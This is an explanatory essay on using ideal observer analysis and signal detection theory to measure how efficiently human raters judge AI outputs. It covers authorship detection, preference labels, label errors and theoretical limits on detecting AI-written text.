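# Ideal observer analysis of human evaluators judging AI outputs

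## What an ideal observer is and how efficiency is defined

Ideal observer analysis, a method from the study of perception, compares a person's performance on a defined task with the best performance the available evidence allows. The ideal observer is a hypothetical judge that reaches this limit by making the best possible use of the evidence. It still makes mistakes where the evidence is ambiguous. Researchers in vision and hearing express the comparison as an efficiency from 0 to 100%.

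People who judge the outputs of AI systems face a task with the same structure. Researchers ask them whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. AI companies ask them which of two answers is better and train models on their choices. Anyone who makes such judgments is a rater, and the ground truth is the correct answer.

Suppose a rater reads many essays, half written by people and half by a model, and classifies 52% of them correctly, when guessing would get about 50%. The two kinds of essay may hardly differ, in which case nobody could do much better and training the rater would waste money. Or they may differ in many ways, nearly all of which the rater misses, in which case training might help a lot. We can't tell which from the score alone. We also need to measure the evidence in the essays themselves, and we need a scale for comparing it with the rater's performance.

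### Sensitivity and criterion

The scale comes from signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Landy introduces it in *Signal Detection Theory* with the example of a walk on a foggy night. You hear something like footsteps, catch a trace of perfume and half see an outline. The theory assumes that you combine these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next and is sometimes high when no one is there.

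Similarly, each essay gives the rater some amount of evidence that a model wrote it. Model-written essays give more on average, but a stiffly written human essay can give a lot, and an essay from a well-prompted model can give very little. The distributions of evidence for the two kinds of essay therefore overlap. The standard version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide.

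Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. The humps coincide when d' is 0, so the judge can only guess, and they overlap only slightly when d' is 3.

The rater also needs a criterion, which is the amount of evidence they require before answering "AI" rather than "human". A suspicious rater sets a lower criterion than a trusting one, but this doesn't change how far apart the distributions of evidence for AI and human outputs are.

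Both quantities come out of two simple counts. The hit rate is the share of AI essays that the rater calls "AI", and the false-alarm rate is the share of human essays that the rater calls "AI". Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The acoustical terminology of ASA Standards gives the same formula. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different thing.)

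Here are three invented raters, each of whom sees equal numbers of human and AI essays.

| Habit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 69% |
| Leans to "AI" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 67% |
| Says "AI" almost every time | 98% | 84% | 1.0 | 57% |

All three separate the essays equally well. The last one has very low accuracy only because its criterion is badly placed. A badly placed criterion is therefore another possible cause of a low score, but it doesn't affect d'.

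The equal-width assumption can fail. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to check it. Experimenters change the payoffs or instructions to get observers to shift their criterion, then see whether hits and false alarms move together along the curve that a fixed d' predicts.

### What the best possible judge does

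The ideal observer reduces an essay's hundreds of features to a single number, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing exactly this evidence if a model wrote the essay, divided by the probability of seeing it if a person did. If a phrase occurs in 6 of every 100 AI essays and 2 of every 100 human ones, finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Any quantity that always rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, such as its logarithm, leads to the same decisions.

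The ideal observer answers "AI" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Landy derives the threshold from the requirement that the judge should gain as much as possible on average:

threshold = (share of human essays ÷ share of AI essays) × (what is at stake on a human essay ÷ what is at stake on an AI essay)

"At stake" means the value of a right answer minus the value of a wrong one. When the shares and stakes are equal, the threshold is 1, and the ideal observer picks the more likely author.

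When one class is rare and the evidence is modest, accuracy barely reflects a judge's skill. Suppose a judge has d' = 1, only 10% of the essays are by a model, and the stakes are equal. The threshold is then 9, and assuming normal distributions, this judge should catch about 4% of the AI essays and wrongly flag about 0.3% of the human ones, for an accuracy of just over 90%. Answering "human" every time without reading the essays would score 90%. The judge is still following the correct policy, which under these conditions is to say "human" nearly always.

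The evidence Landy cites suggests that real people set the criterion badly when one class is much more common than the other. Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists, who look for rare things that are disastrous to miss. They should set a high criterion because the targets are rare, but the harm from a miss is a reason to lower it.

### Efficiency, and why it has a square in it

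With d' in hand for both judges, the definition is short:

efficiency = (d' of the rater ÷ d' of the ideal observer)²

The rater who sorted 52% of the essays correctly has a d' of about 0.10, assuming equal numbers of each kind of essay and no bias toward either answer. If the ideal observer's d' is also 0.10, the rater's efficiency is 100% and there is no room to improve. If the ideal observer's d' is 2 (84% correct), the rater's efficiency is 0.25%. If the essays contain no evidence at all, the ideal d' is zero, efficiency is undefined, and the rater scored above 50% by luck.

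The square looks like a technicality, but it gives the number its meaning. Suppose one cue, a measurable feature such as average sentence length, separates the two kinds of essay by d₁ standard deviations, and another cue, independent of it, separates them by d₂. The ideal observer adds up the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios. For normal curves of equal width this amounts to weighting each cue by its own separation. The gap between the centres of the combined score is then d₁² + d₂², and its standard deviation is the square root of that same sum. Divide the gap by the standard deviation and you get

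d' = √(d₁² + d₂²), so that d'² = d₁² + d₂²

Sensitivities do not add up over independent pieces of evidence, but their squares do. (Cues that largely repeat each other, as word count and paragraph count do, add less.)

If ten independent cues are each worth a d' of 0.5, the ideal observer has d'² = 2.5, or a d' of 1.58, and sorts about 79% of the essays correctly. A rater who uses four of the cues perfectly and ignores the other six has d'² = 1 and sorts 69% correctly. The rater's efficiency is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, which equals the share of cues used. Without squaring d', the ratio would be 63%, which does not match that share.

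So efficiency can be read as the share of the evidence used, though a rater with low efficiency may not have ignored the rest. A rater might attend to all ten cues and still have an efficiency of 40% because their judgment wavers, adding variation that perception researchers call internal noise. An efficiency of 40% means that the rater does as well as an ideal observer with 40% of the evidence, whatever the reason.

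In *Efficiency of graphical perception*, Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989) drew two sets of numbers, one from each of two normal distributions whose means were one standard deviation apart. Each set held between 1 and 20 numbers. They flashed both sets on a screen for 0.3 or 1 second, and the observer had to say which set came from the distribution with the higher mean. Each additional number is an independent piece of evidence, so the ideal observer's d' grows with the square root of the set size.

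With one number in each set, their observer Y.G. and the ideal observer were both right about 76% of the time, so Y.G.'s efficiency was near 100% even though the accuracy was mediocre. With larger sets displayed as scatterplots, Y.G. got more answers right, but the ideal observer improved faster, so Y.G.'s efficiency slowly fell. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that Y.G. was improving.

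The format also made a large difference. Efficiency was around 60% for scatterplots. For tables of digits holding the same information, it was under 10% when the sets were moderately large and seen briefly. Observers seemed to read the digits one after another and run out of time. When observer T.T. saw ten numbers per side for a full second instead of 0.3 seconds, efficiency at judging the mean rose from 16% to 34%. Only two people took part, both highly practised, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between formats.

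Much of the literature instead defines efficiency by holding performance equal and comparing what the ideal observer and the person need to reach it. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, define it as the number of samples the ideal observer needs divided by the number the person needs to do equally well, and note that with normally distributed noise this amounts to a ratio of squares. The ASA Standards entry *efficiency (of a detector)* compares the signal energies that the two need for equal performance, and adds that the detector may be a human or any other decision-making creature or device. This approach is often practical in a laboratory, where the experimenter can adjust an image's contrast until the person reaches, say, 80% correct. Essays have no comparable setting to adjust, so the natural form for raters of AI outputs is the one above, which takes the outputs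 as they are and compares the two sensitivities.

### Where the method comes from

The sample-counting definition of efficiency is the oldest. Legge and colleagues trace it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1925 defined the efficiency of a statistical procedure by the number of observations it needs. The modern ideal observer dates from the 1950s, when Wilson Tanner, Theodore Birdsall and others worked out a general theory of how detectable a signal is. Tanner and Birdsall published the definitions of d' and efficiency (η) in an acoustics journal in 1958.

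Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, explained why the idea had lasted fifty years. A person may do worse on one task than on another because the task offers less information or because they use the information less well. Dividing their performance by the ideal observer's corrects for the available information, so any remaining difference reflects how well they use it. Pelli and Farell (1999) made the same case in *Why use noise?* They had people identify letters in visual noise and found that efficiency changed only about fivefold across a 600-fold range of letter sizes.

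In the late 1970s the physiologist Horace Barlow extended the method from faint lights and tones to patterns. Barlow wanted to know why perception is so stable. The senses might be so crude that false messages don't affect them, or they might use good statistics to discard unreliable messages. A crude mechanism would waste most of the information in a noisy pattern. Barlow's measurements suggested otherwise, with efficiencies of about 50% for telling apart the densities of random dots and 25% for detecting mirror symmetry in a study with B. C. Reeves. *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980) reported an efficiency of up to 50% for symmetry.

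Wilson Geisler's reviews, from 1989 onwards, turned these ideas into a general method: specify the task, specify how states of the world produce the evidence, and derive the best response. An ideal observer serves as a benchmark and as a way to find out which properties of the stimulus matter for the task. Geisler and colleagues caution that it is not meant as a model of real observers.

A benchmark can also be too weak. Gold and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes compare people with an ideal observer that has only part of the information, and that people may then beat it. An efficiency above 100% means that the person is using evidence the ideal observer lacks.

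### Bumps in noise and words in noise

Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, measured efficiency on tasks that resemble reading medical scans. The target was a small blurred bump of light in an image with one of four textures of noise. In the simplest task, the bump appeared on half the trials, always at a place marked by cross-hairs, and the observer said whether it was present. Five observers, one of them a coauthor, each did 2,000 trials per condition, at a contrast that kept them near 80% correct. Average efficiency ranged from 35% to 59%, depending on the texture.

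Then Abbey and Eckstein removed the cross-hairs. The bump was now always present, somewhere in a much larger search area, and the observer had to click on it. People needed roughly twice the contrast to stay at 80% correct, so the task was much harder by the ordinary measure, but efficiency still rose to between 63% and 82%. Three of the observers also did a final version, in which the bump was absent half the time and they had to find it or report that it was not there. Accuracy fell to 76%, but efficiency was the highest of all the versions, at 78% to 92%.

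The difference in efficiency comes mostly from the ideal observer. When cross-hairs mark the location, the ideal observer ignores the rest of the image, but people apparently cannot, and they remain somewhat unsure of the location. Removing the cross-hairs therefore hurts the ideal observer more than it hurts people. Abbey and Eckstein also considered whether people do badly at yes-or-no detection because their criterion drifts from trial to trial. Drift cannot be the main reason, because efficiency was highest in the task where people had to either find the target or report it absent, which also requires a criterion.

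They also found that efficiency was lowest in plain white noise. When they filtered those images to give the noise a texture closer to that of natural scenes, efficiency rose to 66% for detection and 80% for localization. Filtering adds no information about where the bump is, so people used the same evidence better when its form suited them, as they did with the scatterplots.

People are much less efficient at reading. Denis Pelli and Bart Farell tested how well people recognize letters and words in hundreds of thousands of trials. Innovations Report's *Answer to age old question* described the work when it appeared in *Nature* in 2003. People could read a word only if they could identify each of its letters separately, even when the word was "the", "and", "was", "for" or "him", five of the most common three-letter words in English. An ideal observer compares the whole noisy image with each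 word it could be, so it can combine faint traces of every letter into a confident answer. People cannot do this, so their efficiency fell as words got longer, roughly in inverse proportion to word length.

Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, report that people detect a short tone or a small patch of stripes with about 20% efficiency, but identify a word, which has many more parts, with about 1%. They describe this decline with a rule that efficiency is proportional to n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k measures how well the observer combines them. If k = 1, efficiency stays the same as parts are added, and if k = 0, it halves each time the number of parts doubles. The value of k is about 0.1 for the letters of a printed word, which is close to the worst case, and 0.76 for a word that people see and hear at the same time.

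Dubois and colleagues then surveyed 23 papers and concluded that people combine cues well when they perceive them as aspects of one object (k averages 0.89) and poorly when they perceive them as different things (0.37). In most cases, though, Dubois and colleagues had to guess how the original observers had perceived the cues.

These percentages concern faint letters and dim bumps of light, so they don't carry over to people judging prose, but they do show that a raw score is a poor guide to efficiency. The readers in Pelli and Farell's experiments would make almost no mistakes with ordinary print, yet they used very little of the available evidence when it was scarce. Efficiency also depends on the task as well as the person. In the 1999 paper, Pelli and Farell asked one observer to detect letters in noise without naming them, and efficiency was a tenth of what it was for identifying the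 same letters.

Researchers have rarely applied the method to raters of AI outputs. Studies of these raters usually report only accuracy or how often raters agree, so their efficiency nearly always has to be calculated from someone else's accuracies, and the result is only as good as the assumptions behind it. The main difficulty is the denominator, the ideal observer's performance. Abbey and Eckstein could specify the ideal observer exactly because they made their own noise, but nobody can write down the probability of a particular essay given that a person wrote it. In practice, a reference observer, such as a trained classifier, has to stand in for the ideal one, and if it misses some of the evidence, the rater's efficiency comes out too high.

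## Deciding what is judged, what counts as correct and what the rater may use

An essay may contain strong evidence about its topic, weaker evidence about whether a model wrote it, and almost none about whether its claims are true. The ideal observer, meaning the best possible judge, therefore depends on the question, the set of essays and the conditions of judging. We have to specify all three before estimating how well it would do.

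In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) say an experimenter has to specify the possible states of the world (such as "a person wrote this" and "a model wrote this") and the probability of each. The experimenter also has to specify the signal the rater sees, here the text, which carries information about the state. The last two requirements are the answers the rater may give and a scoring rule that assigns a value to every combination of answer and state. Together these determine the best response to each signal, which is the answer with the highest expected score. That answer can still turn out wrong, because a signal can make a state likely without making it certain.

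### Classes, base rates, costs and evidence

The classes need a sharper definition than "human" and "AI". A model may have drafted the whole text or only corrected its grammar, and the ideal observer's d' will be much higher if the AI class contains only unedited drafts. Which model was used also matters. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding, and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two answers came from a person. It was right about 98% of the time when the other answer came from GPT-4, and 92.5% when it came from GPT-5.

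They then gave such pairs to people as a two-alternative forced choice, a task in which the rater sees one item of each class and must say which is which. Sometimes the question was which answer was human, and sometimes which was AI. An ideal observer would do equally well on both, since finding one answer identifies the other. People did not. With GPT-5's answers, their d' was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. Squaring the ratio gives an efficiency about eight times as high for the "which is AI?" question, whatever the ideal observer's d' is. (Zhao and colleagues don't report efficiencies, and the confidence interval for the lower d' runs from 0.07 to 0.48, so the eight is rough.)

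As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI answer or the human one. Its d' was 0.79 for finding AI answers, which were usually longer, and −1.11 for finding human ones. The efficiency formula squares d', which removes the minus sign, so GPT-4 would get a higher efficiency on the question it got systematically wrong. Anyone calculating efficiency should check the sign of d' first.

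A rater's score also depends on which answers are allowed. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants could answer "AI", "human" or "not sure", and the researchers left out the "not sure" answers when they calculated hits and false alarms. Suppose a rater gives a firm answer on 60 of 100 texts and gets 48 of them right, or 80%. If the rater had to guess on the other 40, the score would fall to about 68%. For a fair comparison, the ideal observer needs the same option to answer "not sure".

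The ideal observer knows how often each class occurs, but raters often don't. Suppose a rater with a d' of 1 believes that a model wrote only one essay in ten, and sets the criterion accordingly. If a model wrote half of them, this rater will be right about 52% of the time instead of 69%, assuming normal distributions. The rater's d' is unchanged, and the lost accuracy is arguably the experimenter's fault. Hullman and colleagues looked at 39 studies that had found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best response.

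Raters may neglect the base rate even when they are told it. The introduction to *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* reports research showing that people use base rates almost optimally to interpret ambiguous sights and sounds, but neglect them when guessing someone's occupation from a description. Judging who wrote an essay seems closer to guessing an occupation.

Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the scoring rule and using the same rule to pay and evaluate them. If a company pays raters a bonus for every AI essay they catch but evaluates them on accuracy, their readiness to say "AI" will look like a bias rather than a response to the bonus.

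The ideal observer's accuracy also depends on what evidence it may use. Suppose an AI answer cites a court case. From the text alone, even an ideal observer can judge the citation only by how plausible it looks, but with a legal database it can look the case up. A rater who is right 65% of the time may be close to the ideal observer's accuracy without the database, but far below its accuracy with the database.

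A set of outputs can accidentally contain evidence that the rater was not meant to use. Kersten and Mamassian distinguish the features of the world that a judge has to get right from those that the judge should discount. In an authorship task, the judge should discount the topic. But if all the human essays are about school trips and all the AI essays are about economics, the ideal observer will sort them perfectly by topic, and a rater who judges by style, as intended, will look very inefficient.

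### Authorship, correctness and preference

When raters judge whether a person or a model wrote a text, the experimenter can check their answers against a record of how the text was obtained. The record will be wrong if a paid writer secretly used a chatbot, but the question of who or what wrote the text still has a correct answer.

To establish whether an output is correct, the experimenter usually has to check it, which takes time and money. An expert may need a day to verify a long legal memo. Running a program on a hundred inputs can show that it is broken, but a program that passes may still fail on the next input. The experimenter has to stop checking at some point, so the ground truth may contain errors that the checks missed.

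A preference judgment may have no correct answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a sore knee. Answer A is short and recommends two exercises. Answer B is long and friendly, and wrongly advises a month of rest. A rater with two minutes picks B. Given an hour and some medical textbooks, the same rater would pick A. Across all users, 60% prefer B, but those who follow A have less pain six months later. Whether the rater made a mistake by picking B depends on which of these judgments or outcomes is the target.

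If the target is the rater's own considered choice, picking B was a mistake. The experimenter can find the ground truth by giving raters some of the same pairs again with plenty of time and help. Efficiency then measures how much of the evidence about their considered choice raters use in their quick judgment. Each rater needs a separate ideal observer, because the best prediction of a considered choice depends on what that person values. The considered choice is an imperfect label, because raters may waver or stick to their first answer out of pride.

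If the target is what most people in a population prefer, picking B was correct. Efficiency then measures how well a rater predicts other people's tastes. Raters can disagree for good reasons, but one with unusual tastes will score badly even when choosing as they would on reflection. If the instructions asked which answer the rater preferred, this target penalises raters who follow them and disagree with the majority. The majority preference is also hard to establish from a small panel. When 60% of users prefer B, a random panel of five will favour A about 32% of the time.

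If the target is a later outcome, such as pain after six months, efficiency means much the same as it does for correctness. But outcomes depend on many things that are not in the text, so even the ideal observer may have a low d', and a rater who predicts outcomes poorly may be close to ideal performance.

Efficiency can't be calculated without a target. Hullman and colleagues restrict their framework to judgments that can be scored consistently across participants, which excludes studies of emotional responses. If raters only have to say which answer they like at that moment, we can measure how often they make the same choice again, but not how often they are wrong. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* makes a related criticism of ideal observers in general. Comparing people with an ideal observer can be useful when a scientist wants them to see something highly specific, but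 the scientist has then already decided what there is to see. This criticism seems right to me for preference judgments, and I think reports should never give an efficiency without stating its target.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, at random. A rater who is right 80% of the time gets credit when the answer and the label are both right (80% × 90% = 72%) or both wrong (20% × 10% = 2%). The rater's measured accuracy is therefore 74%, and a perfect judge's is 90%.

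In general, if a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If we know e, we can reverse this: a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

Label errors lower measured accuracy, but they can raise a rater's measured efficiency. Suppose the rater is right 80% of the time and the ideal observer 95%. With equal classes and no bias toward either answer, their d′ values are 1.68 and 3.29, so the rater's efficiency is 26%. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies fall to 74% and 86%, which correspond to d′ values of 1.29 and 2.16. Efficiency rises to 35% because the errors reduce the ideal observer's d′ by a larger proportion. If we instead score only the rater against the faulty labels and use the ideal observer's true d′, efficiency falls to 15%.

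Label errors can distort a rater's score more when they are not random. An expert who labels answers in a hurry may fall for the same confident tone that fools the raters. Suppose a rater judges 80% of two-choice items correctly and 10% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels are on items that the rater also gets wrong, the rater scores 90%, the same as a perfect judge. If they are all on items that the rater gets right, the score is 70%. Rechecking only the items where raters and labels disagree would miss the shared mistakes, so an experimenter should recheck a random sample.

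### Giving the ideal observer the rater's handicaps

An ideal observer with unlimited time and every tool is a harsh standard for a rater who has one minute per essay. We can also define an ideal observer that makes the best possible use of the same minute, or of only certain tools or cues. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* explains that if a person's efficiency rises when we add a constraint to the ideal observer, that constraint accounts for some of the person's shortfall.

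Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, applied this to the eye. One ideal observer worked from the light arriving at the eye, and others worked from the information that remained after the lens and the light receptors had processed it. Geisler found that many effects that researchers had attributed to the nervous system could come from the images themselves or from the early stages of the eye.

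Here is an invented example for a rater with a d' of 1 who has one minute per answer and no search engine.

| What the ideal observer may use | Its d' | Rater's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, search engine, unlimited time | 4 | 6% |
| Whole text, unlimited time | 2 | 25% |
| What a person can read in one minute | 1.25 | 64% |

The lack of a search engine removes three quarters of the evidence, the time limit removes about 61% of what is left, and the rater loses 36% of the remainder. That leaves 25% × 39% × 64%, or about 6%, of the evidence. In this case, training the rater to read more carefully could achieve much less than providing a search engine and more time.

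That is an upper limit on what the search engine could achieve, because real people may use it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss if someone used it optimally, and warns that people may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it the wrong weight.

A full ideal observer is not always necessary. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring how much a piece of information could add to decisions people have already made. For example, we could find the best way to combine raters' verdicts on a set of answers with a record of whether each cited source exists. If the combination does much better than the verdicts alone, the raters were not making full use of the citations.

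If we give the ideal observer the rater's reading speed, memory, wavering attention and mistaken beliefs, the rater's efficiency will approach 100% and we will learn nothing from it. We can easily justify giving it the limits that the experimenter imposed, such as time and tools, but we need independent evidence before adding limits inside the rater's head.

### The objection that "suboptimal" explains little

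Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, argued that perception researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal. Much of their article catalogues ways in which people are not. In one reanalysis, 17 observers each completed four sessions of judging which way a striped pattern was tilted, and they significantly favoured one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. But they did not want to replace the label "optimal" with "suboptimal", because they thought neither explains much.

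One reason is that optimality depends on what someone is trying to achieve, and a person who does badly in an experiment may be sensibly saving time or avoiding boredom. The label is also too flexible, since a researcher can find prior beliefs that would make any decision rule optimal. In the extreme case, even observers who close their eyes and guess are making the best use of the evidence they have. We also can't predict what people will do next just from knowing that they are suboptimal. Rahnev and Denison preferred to build observer models that specify the evidence, the prior beliefs, the costs and the decision rule, and to test each part separately. They still thought a comparison with the optimum "immensely helpful" within a specific model.

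The journal published 27 commentaries. Booth (2018), in *How did that individual make that perceptual decision?*, went further than Rahnev and Denison and argued that only the mechanism needs explaining, not the suboptimality. Others defended the ideal observer as a research tool. Laura Geurts and colleagues cited the finding that people see tilted lines as closer to vertical or horizontal than they are, which is a mistake in an experiment where all tilts are equally common. When researchers modelled people as ideal observers with unknown expectations, they found that those expectations resembled the mix of tilts in natural scenes.

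Andrew Howes and Richard Lewis objected that Rahnev and Denison's models leave the researcher free to pick any plausible decision rule. They would rather calculate the best rule for a mind with stated limits and test whether it predicts behaviour. Rani Moran and Konstantinos Tsetsos showed that such limits can change which rule is best. When noise enters late in the decision process, a judge can do better than the textbook rule by giving less weight to the evidence for the less likely option.

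In their response, Rahnev and Denison distinguished local optimality, which is relative to a particular model, from global optimality, which would account for all of a person's goals and constraints. Experiments can only test local optimality, and the same behaviour can be optimal under one model and suboptimal under another.

Raters' efficiency is specific to a particular task, so the problem of definition matters little as long as the researcher states the task. The complaint about explanation does apply, because low efficiency can have several causes. For example, raters may be hurrying because the company pays per item, which may be sensible for them.

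But whoever relies on the ratings loses the evidence either way. Joachim Meyer made this point about doctors looking for tumours in medical images. Optimality may be elusive in research, but the consequences of errors in the doctors' task are fairly clear, and a large shortfall is a reason to train people, change the procedure, give them better aids or perhaps take them out of the task. Judging AI outputs for a stated purpose is much more like the doctors' task than like developing a theory of perception.

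To choose among those remedies, we need to know where the evidence is lost. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four places where this can happen. People may start with the wrong base rate, fail to take in the evidence, combine it badly with what they already believed, or choose the wrong answer given their beliefs. They may also have misunderstood the task. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four vision experiments with more than two possible answers, and found that most of the information in the sensory representation never reached the stage at which people decide. With raters, we need to find out whether they overlook a false citation or notice it and give it too little weight.

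## Estimating how much evidence the outputs contain

To measure what share of the evidence raters use, we need to know how much the outputs contain. For judgments of authorship, that means working out how well the best possible judge could tell human texts from AI ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this limit for the simplest case, in which every text comes from one of two equally likely sources and the judge knows exactly how probable each text is under each source.

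### The smallest possible error

The best judge names the more likely source, and so is wrong only when the text actually came from the other one. Each possible text therefore adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the average error. Adding these up over all possible texts gives half of the overlap between the two sources. Statisticians call the remainder, 1 minus the overlap, the total variation distance (TV), so

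smallest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

and the best possible accuracy is ½ × (1 + TV). Here is an invented world with only three kinds of essay.

| Kind of essay | Probability if human | Probability if AI | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ornate | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The overlap is 50%, so TV is 0.5 and even the best judge is wrong 25% of the time.

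*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines TV in a different but equivalent way, as the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any one event. In the table, the event "the essay is ornate" has a probability of 60% under one source and 10% under the other, and no other event has a gap of more than 50 points. This definition is useful because a judge's rule also defines an event, "the judge calls the text AI". The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the probabilities of that event under the two sources, so the gap between them can never exceed TV.

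Converting TV to d' requires the usual assumption that both distributions are normal with equal variance. A TV of 0.5 allows 75% accuracy, which corresponds to a d' of 1.35.

A better algorithm can bring a real judge closer to this limit but can't change it. Error-free judgment would require a TV of 1, meaning that no text a person might write could come from the model. As Schnell stresses, the limit applies to a particular observation. It changes if the judge sees more text or can question the writer.

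### Overlap and length

Two papers from the spring of 2023 seemed to disagree about whether anyone could detect AI text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that a detector's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random AI text than to a random human one, so if TV is 0.2, the best possible detector ranks such a pair correctly at most 68% of the time. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

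They then argued that TV would shrink as models improved. They couldn't check this directly, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can estimate a probability for each. Instead they built an artificial language of three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks imitated it more closely. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into five groups and replaced every word with its group. The TV between the grouped versions of GPT-2's output and web text fell as the model got bigger. Grouping words discards evidence, so the TV of the original text is at least as large, and possibly far larger.

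So far the prediction has not come true for undisguised AI prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) that the best detectors now make very few mistakes, even on text from recent models. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to imitate web text, whereas companies also train chatbots to give answers people like, which may leave them with a recognisable style.

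Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but considered a detector that sees many samples, such as all the posts from one Twitter account. As long as the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. By their theorem, the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/TV², so halving the TV roughly quadruples the number. If the TV is 0.1 for a single post, the best possible judge of one post is right only 55% of the time. Assuming normal distributions, about 170 independent posts would raise that to 95%. Sentences in the same passage are not independent, and a second theorem adds terms to the requirement for dependent samples.

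Their experiments support the direction of the effect, but I wouldn't trust the reported sizes. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Assuming normal distributions, a second independent text should raise AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, so something else must have helped. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. But they had only 500 human and 500 machine passages from each collection, and most six-word sequences occur only once in samples that small, so two samples of human writing would also look very different by that measure.

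Schnell reconciles the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues show what happens when the sources become more similar, and Chakraborty and colleagues show how much a judge can learn from the remaining difference. More text can't make the best judge less accurate, but whether errors vanish depends on whether the later text contains new differences.

### An example with marker words

Suppose models overuse certain words, such as "delve". These marker words occur 2 times per 1,000 words in human essays and 6 times per 1,000 in AI essays, and nothing else distinguishes the two. Suppose also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events that occur independently. If the average count is m, the probability of finding exactly k marker words is

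mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

A 500-word essay contains 1 marker word on average if a person wrote it and 3 if a model did. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, an essay with k marker words has a likelihood ratio of 3ᵏ × e⁻² in favor of AI. The ratio is 0.41 for one marker word and 1.22 for two, so the best rule is to answer "AI" when there are at least two. This rule correctly classifies 80% of AI essays and 74% of human essays, for an average accuracy of 77%.

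With 2,000 words, human essays average 4 marker words and AI essays average 12. The likelihood ratio for k marker words is 3ᵏ × e⁻⁸, which first exceeds 1 at eight. The rule now correctly identifies 91% of AI essays and 95% of human ones, so it is right 93% of the time. Its d' has risen from about 1.5 to about 3.0, so the square of d' has roughly quadrupled, as expected with four times as much independent evidence.

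### Classifiers as reference observers

Nobody can do this calculation for real essays, and Schnell doubts that human writing has a single distribution. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph write very differently. AI writing also varies with the model, the prompt, the settings and any later editing. An experimenter has to pick a collection of human texts and a collection of AI texts, and even then has only a sample of each.

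The usual substitute is a reference observer, a classifier that the experimenter trains on some of the texts and tests on the rest. The test texts must be new to it, because a classifier can memorise its training texts and score 100% on them without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. Related texts should also stay in the same set. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained detectors on single sentences from scientific abstracts and never split an abstract's sentences between the training and test sets. The experimenter then calculates the classifier's d' from its hits and false alarms on the test texts, as for a rater.

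A classifier can't outperform the ideal observer on new texts except by luck, but it can easily do worse. Its performance then underestimates the evidence in the texts, which makes raters look more efficient than they are. For example, a classifier that recognises only half of the marker words in the 2,000-word essays would find an average of 2 in human essays and 6 in AI essays, and would be right 85% of the time instead of 93%. Its squared d' would be half the ideal observer's, so every rater's estimated efficiency would be twice the true value. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a true efficiency of 74%, but the estimate would be 149%.

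A result above 100% shows that something is wrong, unless it is due to chance in a small sample. The same error is harder to spot when it turns a true 20% into an apparent 40%.

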